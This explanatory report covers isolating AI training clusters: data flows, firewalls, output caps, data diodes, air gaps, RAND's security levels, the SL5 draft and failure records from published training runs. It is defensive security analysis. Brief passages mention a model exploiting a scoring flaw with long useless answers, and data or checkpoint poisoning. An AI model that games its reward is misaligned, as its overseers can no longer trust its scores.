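# Isolating AI training clusters: data intake, debugging and the cost of limiting outbound traffic

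## What a training cluster exchanges with the outside world

An AI training cluster is a set of computers, often many thousands, that work together to produce an AI model. Specialised processors such as graphics chips do most of the calculation, and very fast links join them. Isolating a cluster means removing or restricting its connections to outside networks, mainly to prevent theft of the model. Isolation makes training harder, because a training run depends on inputs from outside and the people who supervise it need to see its results.

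### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They begin as random values, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they combine the computing power, data and improvements in method that make AI development expensive. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves who copy the weights avoid those costs. They still need computers to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They also need to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, though they might be able to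 work it out from the weights.

Training proceeds in small steps. In each step, the cluster runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error. These results are the gradients. Most training programs keep running averages for each weight, usually one of its past gradients and one of their squares, and use both to set the size of the next change instead of applying the gradients directly. These averages form the optimizer state, which a developer needs to continue an interrupted run but not to run the finished model.

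*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes hardware failures in large AI data centres as daily and sometimes hourly events, and warns that the failure of a single computer can halt a run of several weeks. Developers therefore frequently save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and usually the optimizer state from which training can resume. Because each checkpoint contains the complete weights, it is also a target for theft. RAND lists forgotten checkpoints among the less guarded copies that attackers may find easier to reach than the original.

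Training a modern language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and other material. Developers can collect and prepare this material beforehand, so the cluster can read it from its own storage. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in training environments, such as a sandbox where it writes and runs code, or a web browser. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an environment includes the live web, training requires contact with the outside world.

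### Inbound and outbound traffic

Training data makes up most of what enters a cluster. It includes text, images, video and audio, and developers often add to it during a run. Guo and Tomlinson describe data transfer nodes, which are machines at the edge of the data centre that move data between outside storage and the fast internal storage without interrupting training.

Software is a much smaller inbound flow, but more dangerous per byte. Part of it is the developer's own training code, which engineers correct and extend during the run. Much of the rest consists of outside packages, many of them open source. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious package called torchtriton into the pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, and extracted sensitive data from the systems that installed it. Users downloaded the package as part of a normal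 update, so the attackers did not have to break into those systems.

Firmware, the low-level software in processors, network cards and storage controllers, also needs updates from the hardware manufacturers. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system. The firmware in the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each server's motherboard, is one sensitive example because administrators can use the controller to restart or reconfigure the server remotely. Administrators and researchers also send commands to start a job, stop it or change a setting. These commands use almost no network capacity, but anyone who can send them controls the training run.

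Outbound data includes logs and metrics, which record the model's error over time, the temperature and faults of the hardware, and the messages that programs print when they fail. Researchers also want sample outputs, to see what the model has learned and whether it is exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Whole checkpoints may also leave the cluster for backup, testing elsewhere or release as a product.

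When a developer spreads one run over several data centres, the sites must also exchange gradients with each other to keep their copies of the model synchronised. In a single-cluster run, the processors exchange gradients constantly and in enormous volume, but all of this traffic stays inside the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train together.

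Finally, the cluster sends requests to outside services when the model searches the web during reinforcement learning, when another company's model is used to score an answer, or when a missing package must be downloaded. These requests are short, and the responses are usually longer. But any ordinary download requires some outbound traffic, because the receiving computer must ask for the file and confirm that each piece arrived, and an attacker can hide information in those messages.

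### Degrees of isolation

The value of a barrier depends on what it still prevents once an attacker controls software inside it. In AI work, an attacker could realistically gain that control. RAND judged common machine-learning software unlikely to be secure because it relies on so many other packages, and expects capable states to know of several undisclosed flaws in widely used programs at any time.

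The weakest barrier is a set of firewall rules. A firewall blocks connections that are not on a list of permitted ones, but an attacker inside the cluster can use a permitted connection, for example by disguising weights as an encrypted backup to an approved storage service. The rules do not limit how much data leaves, and a link of 10 gigabits per second can carry a terabyte in less than fifteen minutes. Firewalls also depend on people setting them up correctly. RAND cites a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, where a misconfigured firewall gave an intruder access to the account information of 80,000 customers.

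An outbound cap limits how much data of any kind can leave in a given time. If software enforces the cap, an attacker who controls that software can lift it, so stronger versions enforce it in hardware, such as a cable that cannot carry more than a set rate. The cap must apply to the total across all connections, or an attacker can get around it by using several. Even with an effective cap, an attacker can still send out passwords, source code or, slowly, model weights, and can receive new instructions at full speed.

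A one-way link, or data diode, lets data pass in only one direction. A common design puts a light transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, with no return fibre. An inward link delivers training data and any attack hidden in it, but the attacker cannot use the link to send anything back. The sender also never learns whether a file arrived intact, so it has to add redundancy or send the file again. An outward link blocks commands from outside but does not by itself prevent theft, since a fast link could carry the entire model out. RAND suggests using outward diodes to copy monitoring logs to a separate network where an intruder cannot edit them.

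An air gap means the protected system has no network connection to the outside. People carry data across it on drives or discs, and an attacker inside has to exploit those transfers or find a more unusual channel. RAND cites a count by the security company ESET of 17 families of malicious software that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years, all probably the work of states. Researchers have also shown that malicious software can transmit data through a computer's internal speaker.

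Mistakes also breach air gaps. One expert told RAND that unintended communication with the internet occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that automatically test their isolation. An attacker may provoke such a mistake by disrupting an important service, so that staff rushing to fix it connect a debugging device to the isolated system. A stalled training run would put staff under similar pressure, because it costs its owner money every hour.

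An air gap is not necessarily stronger than a cap on outbound traffic in every respect, because a person can carry out a whole model on a single large drive in a pocket. RAND therefore pairs its isolated network with a limit on the data that may leave by any route, including physical media.

### Why theft and training pull in different directions

Most of the bulk traffic that training requires flows into the cluster. The reports that people need from a run, such as error curves, failure messages and text samples, are small compared with a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes and which a thief would have to move out. An operator can therefore limit outbound bandwidth while keeping inbound bandwidth high, which will hinder a thief far more than a researcher.

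The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the permitted outbound rate. At 400 kilobytes an hour, which RAND gives as an example for one server, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years, although thieves can compress the weights and may not need all of them.

A hardware cap on outbound traffic relies unusually little on other defences. Access controls fail if an attacker steals the right password, monitoring fails if nobody recognises the attack, and both consist of software with flaws that the defender may not know about. A cable with a fixed maximum rate keeps to that rate even when these defences fail. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, therefore uses a hardware cap as the last line of defence, one that should hold even when attempts at theft go undetected.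 The defender must still know every route out of the building, because a forgotten maintenance line or an unsearched bag would bypass the cap.

The draft also states the underlying assumption that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. That assumption fails for some activities. A developer that regularly exports checkpoints, or synchronises one training run across several sites over a network, sends out data on the scale of the weights. A public service that answers millions of users also sends out a great deal of text. The asymmetry is therefore strongest for a single-site cluster that only trains, and weaker for an AI data centre that also serves customers.

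### Sabotage and small secrets

Limiting outbound traffic does not protect against sabotage through inbound data, because that attack succeeds without anything leaving the cluster. In data poisoning, an attacker alters training material so that the model performs worse or acquires a hidden behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available detection methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers and the problem unsolved. Allowing large inbound transfers makes a cluster with capped outbound traffic workable, but it also makes poisoning harder to guard against, since every additional terabyte of data needs screening.

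An attacker who controls software inside the cluster can do damage more directly, by deleting checkpoints or tampering with them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists checkpoint poisoning and weight theft as incidents operators should prepare to respond to. In *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that the motive for sabotage will grow as AI systems take over more of AI research. If progress becomes very fast, a developer that loses weeks to a hidden fault may never catch up with its rivals, and a fault could cause that delay just by gradually wasting resources.

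Small secrets also escape. The most important ones for an AI developer are what a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), calls algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements of this kind halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Yet a single insight may fit into a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out, and that much text would pass through RAND's 400-kilobyte-an-hour connection in seconds.

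Most of these secrets also exist outside the cluster. Researchers keep them on laptops, in documents and in their heads, and can give them away in conversation or leave them visible on a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge among staff so that few people hold all of it, in addition to protecting the weights. Protecting the weights also helps protect the algorithms, since stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. But a developer could guard its weights very well and still lose its algorithms, so the case for an outbound cap rests on protecting the weights.

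### RAND's five levels and the open question

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professional attackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, and SL5 the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Limits on outbound traffic become stricter from SL3 to SL5. At SL3, a capped connection is one of several acceptable ways to give researchers access to weights. At SL4, hardware must limit all continuous output, and at SL5, RAND expects training to take place in a completely isolated network. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable.

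The specialists whom RAND consulted disagreed sharply about limiting output. Some thought that a developer could do it without much harm to legitimate work and gain a very useful defence. Others called it ineffective and said that it would severely hamper such work. The disagreement depends on facts about training that can be checked, at least in part. A run needs large deliveries of data, frequent changes to code, close inspection of saved model states and quick experiments by researchers. Judging between the two views requires knowing which of these can continue inside an isolated or capped cluster, how much slower the work becomes, and whether competing developers would accept that slowdown.

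## What published training runs show about data, failures and human intervention

The most detailed public evidence on what a training run needs comes from the technical papers that developers often release with open-weight models, and from companies' studies of their own training infrastructure. Meta has published several such papers since 2022. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Lablup, which supplies software for managing AI clusters, have published studies based on months of operating records. These papers show how much data goes into a run, how often it stops, how often engineers change its code and what they look at when something goes wrong.

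### How much data goes in

The text used to train a large model takes up less than 100 terabytes, although training is commonly said to "consume petabytes" (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). Meta trained its Llama 3 models, the largest of which has 405 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025). Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives an average of 3.94 characters per token for a sample of English. At one byte per character, the finished corpus comes to about 59 terabytes, and storing each token as a four-byte number takes nearly the same space. A link of 10 gigabits per second could deliver all of it in about 13 hours. If the cluster reads the corpus once over two months, it needs about 12 megabytes per second, roughly a tenth of what an ordinary office network cable can carry.

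The petabytes may come from the size of the storage systems. Meta's had a capacity of 240 petabytes, about 4,000 times the size of the text, and handling sudden bursts of checkpoints was one of the hardest parts of running it. Checkpoints also fill storage much faster than text does. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analyses the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on 480 of a cluster's 504 graphics processing units (GPUs). Stored data grew from 450 to 963 terabytes in 55 days, mainly because checkpoints of about 1.3 terabytes each piled up. At the start of a session, each of the 60 servers loaded about 200 gigabytes into memory over 25 minutes. After that, the servers read almost nothing from storage.

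Raw data can be much larger than the text kept for training, because a web crawl also contains page code, duplicates and junk. If filters kept 2 percent of a crawl, a 60-terabyte corpus would start out as 3 petabytes. An hour of video at 5 megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, so a million hours would exceed 2 petabytes and need about three weeks on the same 10-gigabit link. These are illustrative calculations, not sizes reported by a developer, but they show where the claim about petabytes could hold. Developers do train on such material. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining sequence that starts with text and adds images and other media later.

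Most of the filtering of raw text can happen before the training run, on machines that never hold the new model's weights. For Llama 3, Meta removed pages from websites likely to contain personal information or unsafe content, sorted documents into 176 languages, deleted duplicate documents and lines, and discarded low-quality text using simple rules and small models. A classifier built on Llama 2 ranked non-English documents by quality, and another identified topics over-represented on the web, such as entertainment, so that Meta could reduce their share. To choose the final mixture, Meta trained several small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict how a large model would perform.

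Some data work requires valuable weights. To judge a new dataset, Meta took a half-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and continued its training on 40 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from the new dataset. In later stages of training, Meta generated training examples with its latest models. A developer that isolates its weights would have to do this work inside the protected network or use a less sensitive model.

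The corpus can also change after the run has started. During pretraining, Meta raised the share of non-English and mathematical text, reduced the share of sources that turned out to be poor, and late in the run added recent web pages to give the model knowledge of newer events. An isolated cluster would therefore need a way to accept more data during a run. But Meta describes these as planned changes to the data mixture and does not indicate that the training program had to fetch pages from the web during the run.

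### How often runs stop and who restarts them

Most large runs are synchronous, so all processors must finish a step before any can begin the next. One broken chip can stop thousands of working ones. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating such faults, divides recovery into saving checkpoints, diagnosing the failure and restarting. Software can do all three if the fault is familiar.

Early large runs relied much more on people. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. For each one, engineers paused the run, tested the servers, set aside the suspicious ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 servers and estimated from this that there had been another 70 or more automatic restarts, which would mean people handled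 about a third of the restarts. *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the run, describes the on-call engineers' 114-page logbook and includes a calculation that the job was running only 52 to 59 percent of the time. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large scale language models with OPT-175B* presents the logbook's release partly as a way to disclose the human effort involved.

Two years later, Meta had automated most of this work. During 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining on up to 16,384 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update firmware or datasets. About 78 percent of the 419 unplanned stops had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, most often faulty GPUs or their memory. The cluster still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. Engineers had to do what Meta calls "significant" manual work only three times, though that count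 may leave out smaller interventions.

ByteDance's records cover many more jobs. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. (The figures here come from their table, whose totals differ slightly from those in their text.) Errors reported by the GPU software made up 36 percent. In another 10 percent, the job hung, making no progress but reporting no error. Engineers caused 17 percent by stopping a job to change code or data. The paper also follows two production runs on 9,600 GPUs. One had 175 incidents in three months, and the other had 125 in one month. These counts include only incidents that ByteDance's software resolved by removing faulty machines, reversing bad code or restarting the job.

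Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, list 678 unexpected interruptions during Meta's pretraining on about 32,000 GPUs. The rate was 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 4 for Llama 3. Software handled most of the interruptions in the newer run well, but 37 involved wrong numbers without a visible breakdown, and these often required human intervention. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took between several hours and several days.

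Smaller developers may depend much more on their staff. In Lablup's study, 17 of 21 recoveries were manual. Median downtime was 3.3 hours for the manual recoveries and 1.9 hours for the four automatic ones. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours because such failures could happen at night or on a weekend. Automatic retries failed to restart training in eight of twelve sequences, and in one of them retries failed 30 times in a row because nobody had fixed the underlying problem.

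| Run | GPUs | Period | Recorded stops | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Meta, 2021–22) | 992 | 2 months | 105 or more restarts for hardware failures | At least 35 manual restarts |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta, 2024) | Up to 16,384 | 54 days | 466 | Significant manual work in 3 cases |
| ByteDance, model with over 70 billion weights | 9,600 | 3 months | 175 resolved incidents | 20 restarts to change code or data |
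| ByteDance, model with over 200 billion weights | 9,600 | 1 month | 125 resolved incidents | 31 restarts to change code or data |
| Meta, recurring job (2026) | About 32,000 | Not stated | 678 unexpected | Manual investigation in many of 37 cases of wrong numbers |
| Solar Open (2025) | 480 | 73 days | 21 recoveries studied | 17 manual recoveries |

The developers counted different things, so the rows do not give a precise ranking. But the run with the highest share of manual recoveries was also the smallest, which suggests that the need for people depends more on software and spare machines than on size. The Solar Open cluster had three spare servers, but these were often unavailable because operators had moved suspect machines to other work. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs with four spare servers and hardware problems almost every week. Hardware failures were the main cause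 of interruptions in the training of TeleChat2, another language model. Its core hardware averaged four days between failures, and the longest unbroken session lasted 288 hours, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025).

Many failures can be fixed by restarting the job on the same hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which this solved 22.7 percent of failures in large ByteDance jobs and 73 percent on a cluster of 256 GPUs. A local program can restart the job without an outside connection.

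Other repairs depend on systems beyond the training job. ByteDance keeps spare machines ready by installing a standard software image and downloading libraries onto them in advance. In an isolated cluster, the image and libraries would have to come from an internal store. In the Solar Open cluster, nobody renewed the GPU licences after technicians replaced hardware, so the new machines could not join the run and automatic restarts failed for hours. The operators later switched to licences that could move between machines. An isolated cluster would also need a licensing system that works without contacting the supplier.

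Larger clusters leave less time for human decisions. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting everything would take up to 10 of those minutes, leaving 8 for training, or 44 percent. They therefore divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. This reduces the stall to 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent training to 80 percent. With failures this frequent, people could not approve each restart even in an open cluster, so isolation would add little to the time lost to routine failures as long as the recovery software and its supporting systems are inside the boundary. The groups occupy several buildings, however, and exchange gradients between them, so the boundary would have to enclose all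 those buildings and the cables that join them.

### How often developers change code during a run

Developers rarely finish the training code before training starts. Some problems appear only at full scale, and a run of several months gives engineers time to make the code faster. Wan and colleagues recorded 20 restarts for code or data changes in their three-month run, about one every four or five days, and 31 in their one-month run, about one a day. The one-month run trained a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. This design needed more custom code and led to more reversals of faulty changes.

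ByteDance measured the share of the chips' theoretical calculating speed that the training program used. The changes raised this share during the run by a factor of 1.25 for the first model and 1.58 for the second. Freezing all code on the first day would have given up these gains, and would probably have slowed training much more than a short wait for each review.

ByteDance already delays most changes to a training run. It stops the run immediately for an urgent bug fix, but saves less important updates until the next failure, when the run has to restart anyway. If no failure happens within a set window, such as 24 hours, it applies the updates at the end of that window. The restart takes about a minute because the machines keep their software environment. A security team could use the waiting period to review and sign ordinary changes without necessarily delaying the run. Urgent fixes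 are harder to review because thousands of processors may sit idle while reviewers read the code.

Some changes come from outside the company. During the OPT run, engineers switched to a newer version of Megatron, a published program for splitting a model across many chips. The Solar Open run used a pre-release build of PyTorch from August 2025 because its chips were new and another software tool did not yet support the version of Nvidia's software that they needed. An earlier pre-release version of PyTorch carried the malicious torchtriton package in 2022. Developers with the newest hardware may therefore have the strongest reason to install software that few people have tested.

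Hardware problems can also require outside updates. Salpekar and colleagues attribute a growing number of storage-drive failures to a serious firmware bug that stopped the drives from accepting new data. Software removed the affected servers from the run, but a permanent fix for such a bug normally has to come from the manufacturer.

Bugs in the developer's own code can set a run back further than any of these failures. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, trained a small model called SmolLM3 on 11 trillion tokens and described the work in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). After 1 trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than expected. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that the program split the model across several GPUs and gave them all the same starting number for their random values, when each should have had a different one. The team had to restart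 from the beginning. Another summary, *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, puts the team's experiments and debugging at more than 160,000 GPU-hours, over half the number used for the final run. A developer that isolates only the final run would leave much of its research in an ordinary environment. Isolating the experiments as well would affect far more of the researchers' working day.

### How engineers find a fault

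Engineers first look at a few curves, the most important of which shows the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss should fall slowly. A sudden rise is called a loss spike, and if the loss keeps rising, the run is diverging. Another curve shows the size of the gradients. ByteDance's monitoring software raises an alarm if the loss or the gradient size grows fivefold or becomes NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero.

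When the loss spiked, the OPT engineers compared it with the size of the values in the model's last layer and with the loss scale, a factor by which the program multiplies the loss so that very small gradients do not round to zero. The program lowers this factor when numbers become too large, so a collapse towards zero is a sign of trouble. The engineers looked for an earlier checkpoint at which the factor was still at least 1 and after which the values in the last layer had begun to shrink. They lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, and restarted from that checkpoint. They also tried a different optimizer but went back to the old one when progress stalled. All these decisions required judgement, but the engineers could make them from a few curves, without copying the model out of the cluster.

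Such interventions may have become less common. Meta saw few loss spikes while training Llama 3 405B and never had to intervene to stop the run from diverging.

**A silently faulty chip.** Some damaged processors keep running and produce wrong results without reporting an error. Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to this problem, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). When an invalid number appears, ByteDance proceeds as follows:

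1. The software pauses training and runs standard tests on the chips and the network between them. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only about 70 percent of these silent faults, so a clean result does not settle the matter.
2. Every machine loads the same small test model and performs one training step on the same input. All results should match bit for bit, and the software removes any machine whose result differs.
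3. If all the results match, the software restarts the run in case the fault was temporary.
4. If the problem returns, the software reverses recent code changes and tries again.
5. As a last resort, it divides the machines into groups, repeats part of the job on each group, and then does so again with a different division.

The last step is to divide the machines into groups in two different ways and find the machine that is in a failing group both times. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The first division puts neighbours together in groups of four, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second puts every sixth machine together, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so if there is only one faulty machine, it must be that one. Only 1.23 percent of failures in 19 large jobs required this method. Incidents with invalid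 numbers took 71 minutes to resolve on average, while most other kinds took less than two minutes.

Sometimes engineers have to examine a model's weights. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring weights in a model with 2 trillion had jumped to values above 10 million. Engineers worked out which server had stored that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. Meta also runs the same short training job several times under conditions that should make every result identical, and then compares the checkpoints. A program has to read all the weights to find such errors, but it could do this inside an isolated cluster and report only a position in the model and the name of a server. Engineers would need permission to run new analyses quickly, because they can't know in advance which analysis will reveal the next fault.

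Bad training data can also cause invalid numbers and loss spikes. To tell the causes apart, engineers can return to a checkpoint from before the problem and repeat the same steps with the same data. If the problem recurs at the same batch on different machines, they can suspect the data or the code. If it disappears, a hardware fault is more likely. This method works only if the steps are repeated exactly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model trained in seven segments, whose developers used hashes, short digital fingerprints of data, to check that the repeated steps after each restart matched the originals. Engineers can skip a bad batch once they have found it, as ByteDance does, or remove whole sources beforehand. The OPT team left out parts of a public text collection that had increased the risk of gradient spikes in a much smaller model. Because the text came from outside the cluster,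 engineers who knew the number of a suspicious batch could read it in the original copy.

When a training job hangs, the operator has to find the one machine that all the others are waiting for. ByteDance's software records which function each process is executing. Most healthy machines show the same record, so the software looks for machines that differ and removes the group they belong to. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, this may mean removing eight machines although only one or two are faulty. Training continues while the company tests the removed machines, which took several days in one case. Meta's comparable tool stores less than 1 megabyte of records per GPU and completes an analysis in under five seconds. When its designers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, it identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases.

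Monitoring a training run produces little data. The Solar Open cluster recorded 751 kinds of measurement every 30 seconds, which came to 126 gigabytes in 55 days before compression. But interpreting the measurements can require specialists from several companies. When training grew to 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of minutes. Staff from the model developer, the cloud operator, Nvidia, the storage supplier and Lablup compared their measurements on a common timeline. They found that the storage system was receiving many small, scattered requests instead of the long, continuous reads that the training program was meant to make. After changes to both the program and the storage system, loading took less than eight minutes. The problem had not appeared in tests on two to four servers, so the specialists could not have solved it before moving to the full cluster.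 In an isolated facility, the suppliers' engineers would need clearance to enter, or the operator would have to export enough measurements for them to work with.

### Outside services in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a wider range of failures that people may need to judge by reading the model's output. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, has separate entries for answers that grow too long, repetition, faulty rewards and errors where programs connect. Normal hardware measurements would not reveal that a model has learned to score highly with long, useless answers, so researchers have to look at samples.

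The training environments may also depend on services that the developer does not control. They fall into four groups:

| Service | What leaves the cluster | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Live website or search engine | Search terms, page addresses and text typed into forms | Web pages and search results |
| Package registry, a public library of software | Names and versions of packages | Code that will run inside the environment |
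| Outside grader, either a person or another company's model | The complete answer | A score, preference or correction |
| Vendor's environment or tool | Each action that the model takes | The result of the action |

A grader receives the most text per task because it evaluates the answer. A package registry receives very little but returns code, so it is a bigger danger to the cluster itself. Websites and vendors' tools can also change between attempts, so engineers cannot repeat a failed episode exactly. Recorded pages and local copies of packages would avoid some of these problems, if the model can learn as well from them as from the live versions.

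Public accounts do not give enough information to estimate how many environments use such services. The operating studies from Meta, ByteDance and Lablup deal with pretraining. ByteDance recorded 128 "external service" errors, 0.2 percent of all incidents, but this is a count of failures, not of use, and the services may have been ByteDance's own. Both ByteDance and the Solar Open team tracked their runs with software from Weights & Biases. A developer can host such software on its own servers, so using it does not always mean sending data to the vendor.

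Meta's account of Llama 3 partly describes the outside contact needed after pretraining. Meta used a simpler method than reinforcement learning, but it still needed human judgement. In each of six rounds, people held conversations with several of the latest models, compared two answers at each turn and sometimes wrote a better one. Meta used their choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. It then generated between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt with the language model and used the reward model to select the best for further training. Generating and selecting these answers could happen entirely inside an isolated cluster. The conversations would require outside contact unless the human raters worked inside the facility, but they involved only text, with an average answer of 284 tokens.

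### Gaps in the public record

Few training runs have full public records, and those that do are mostly old. *ML Engineering* (2024) lists public training logbooks, including those for OPT-175B, BLOOM-176B and GLM-130B, all open models from 2022. The developers of the strongest closed models would have the most to protect, but they publish much less about daily operations. They may use reinforcement learning, outside graders and continual code changes in considerably different ways from Meta or ByteDance.

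Among the newer papers, ByteDance and Meta wrote theirs to present recovery systems they had built, and Lablup sells the kind of software whose automatic restarts it compares with manual ones. That comparison favours the software, since Lablup counts a series of automatic attempts as one success but counts each manual attempt separately. The papers record machine failures carefully but include little about how many engineers were on call, how often they opened a checkpoint or how long they waited for permission to do so. Isolation would slow down this human work most.

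None of these developers reports a run in an air-gapped cluster or under a cap on outbound traffic, and some of their practices would conflict with such limits. For example, the summary *smol training HF* (2025) notes that Hugging Face saved SmolLM3 checkpoints every two hours and uploaded them to Amazon's cloud storage to keep local drives from filling up. The complete weights therefore left the training machines many times a day. More local storage could have replaced the uploads. Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison for a run with such changes throughout, so the slowdown from isolation has to be estimated from the separate data flows and delays.

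## What written security designs allow and forbid

Security specialists have written detailed plans for isolated AI development. The most complete are RAND's 2024 report and a draft standard by the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group working towards Security Level 5. The plans show what these specialists consider workable, but contain no measurements from a training run under the proposed rules. RAND relied heavily on interviews with 32 specialists. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the task force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, data-centre operators and chip suppliers.

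### How researchers may reach the weights

Under RAND's SL3, researchers may work with a model's weights but may not open or copy them like an ordinary file. Every copy must be behind at least one of three kinds of barrier.

**Approved functions.** The security team approves a small set of functions after confirming that they are hard to misuse for extracting the weights. For fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, RAND suggests one function that runs an input through the model and returns the values from the last layer, and another that takes gradients for the last layer and returns gradients for the input. The team has to check carefully, because even a function that returns a single weight is unsafe if a program can call it once for every weight and rebuild the model.

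In a capped-output design, researchers can run any code they like on a server that limits the total data it sends out, for example to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year.

In an isolated room, engineers can run any code and see as much output as they want on computers with no outside connections. Guards or other measures stop people from carrying storage devices in or out. RAND considers this promising for work that needs the most flexibility, though it is more expensive and harder to extend to many people.

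RAND would allow up to 100 people to use the capped server, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to copy the weights. It warns that many current ways of working meet none of these conditions, because popular software for debugging and interpretability (research into how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour) gives its user the full weights. Engineers could presumably still run that software in the isolated room, but they would lose the convenience of using it at their own desks.

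Code changes also slow down at SL3. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and security staff must review sensitive actions before they take effect. RAND acknowledges that this review may cause a significant delay.

The higher levels keep these requirements and add others:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the weights | One of the three barriers | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on output and special hardware at every outside interface | A completely isolated network, except for models in production |
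| Software | As little outside code as possible in programs that access the weights | A strict list of permitted applications | Only software from the developer itself or an extremely reliable supplier |
| Physical access | Data centre guarded or locked at all times | No personal devices near the system | Supervision of everyone who enters |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping a system running. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault, which keeps an attacker from creating an opening by provoking an emergency.

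The specialists disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and working culture. Some believed SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also gave widely different estimates of the stricter measures' cost. RAND's report therefore lists restrictions without an agreed estimate of how much they would slow research.

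### A network within a network

Version 0.1 of the task force's draft is dated March 2026. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it began with requirements that take years to meet, such as new buildings and new chip features. It wrote the draft as additions to the US government's main catalogue of security controls. It plans to add more requirements, so later versions may restrict work that this one does not.

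Developers would create, train and use their protected models on the SL5 Network, which has no connection to outside networks. The SL5 Network contains the Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and every system that reads them directly. A researcher on the SL5 Network can send approved code and requests into an enclave and receive results, but hardware limits how fast data can leave. The task force calls the enclaves air-gapped, although they have controlled connections to the SL5 Network. To steal weights over the network, an attacker would have to get them past the hardware cap and then across the air gap around the SL5 Network.

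The task force suggests several ways to use less of the permitted outbound capacity:

- A developer can put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave.
- Programs inside can summarise results before sending them out, or remove the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.
- A powerful model inside can send out a short plan for an experiment, and less capable models on the SL5 Network can carry it out.

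Each enclave must lie within a single facility, and developers may not connect enclaves at different facilities by network. To move more data than the cap allows, such as a full checkpoint, staff must carry it on encrypted drives. This works for an occasional copy but not for the constant exchange of gradients between distant sites, so Microsoft's linked data centres would break the rule against network connections between facilities.

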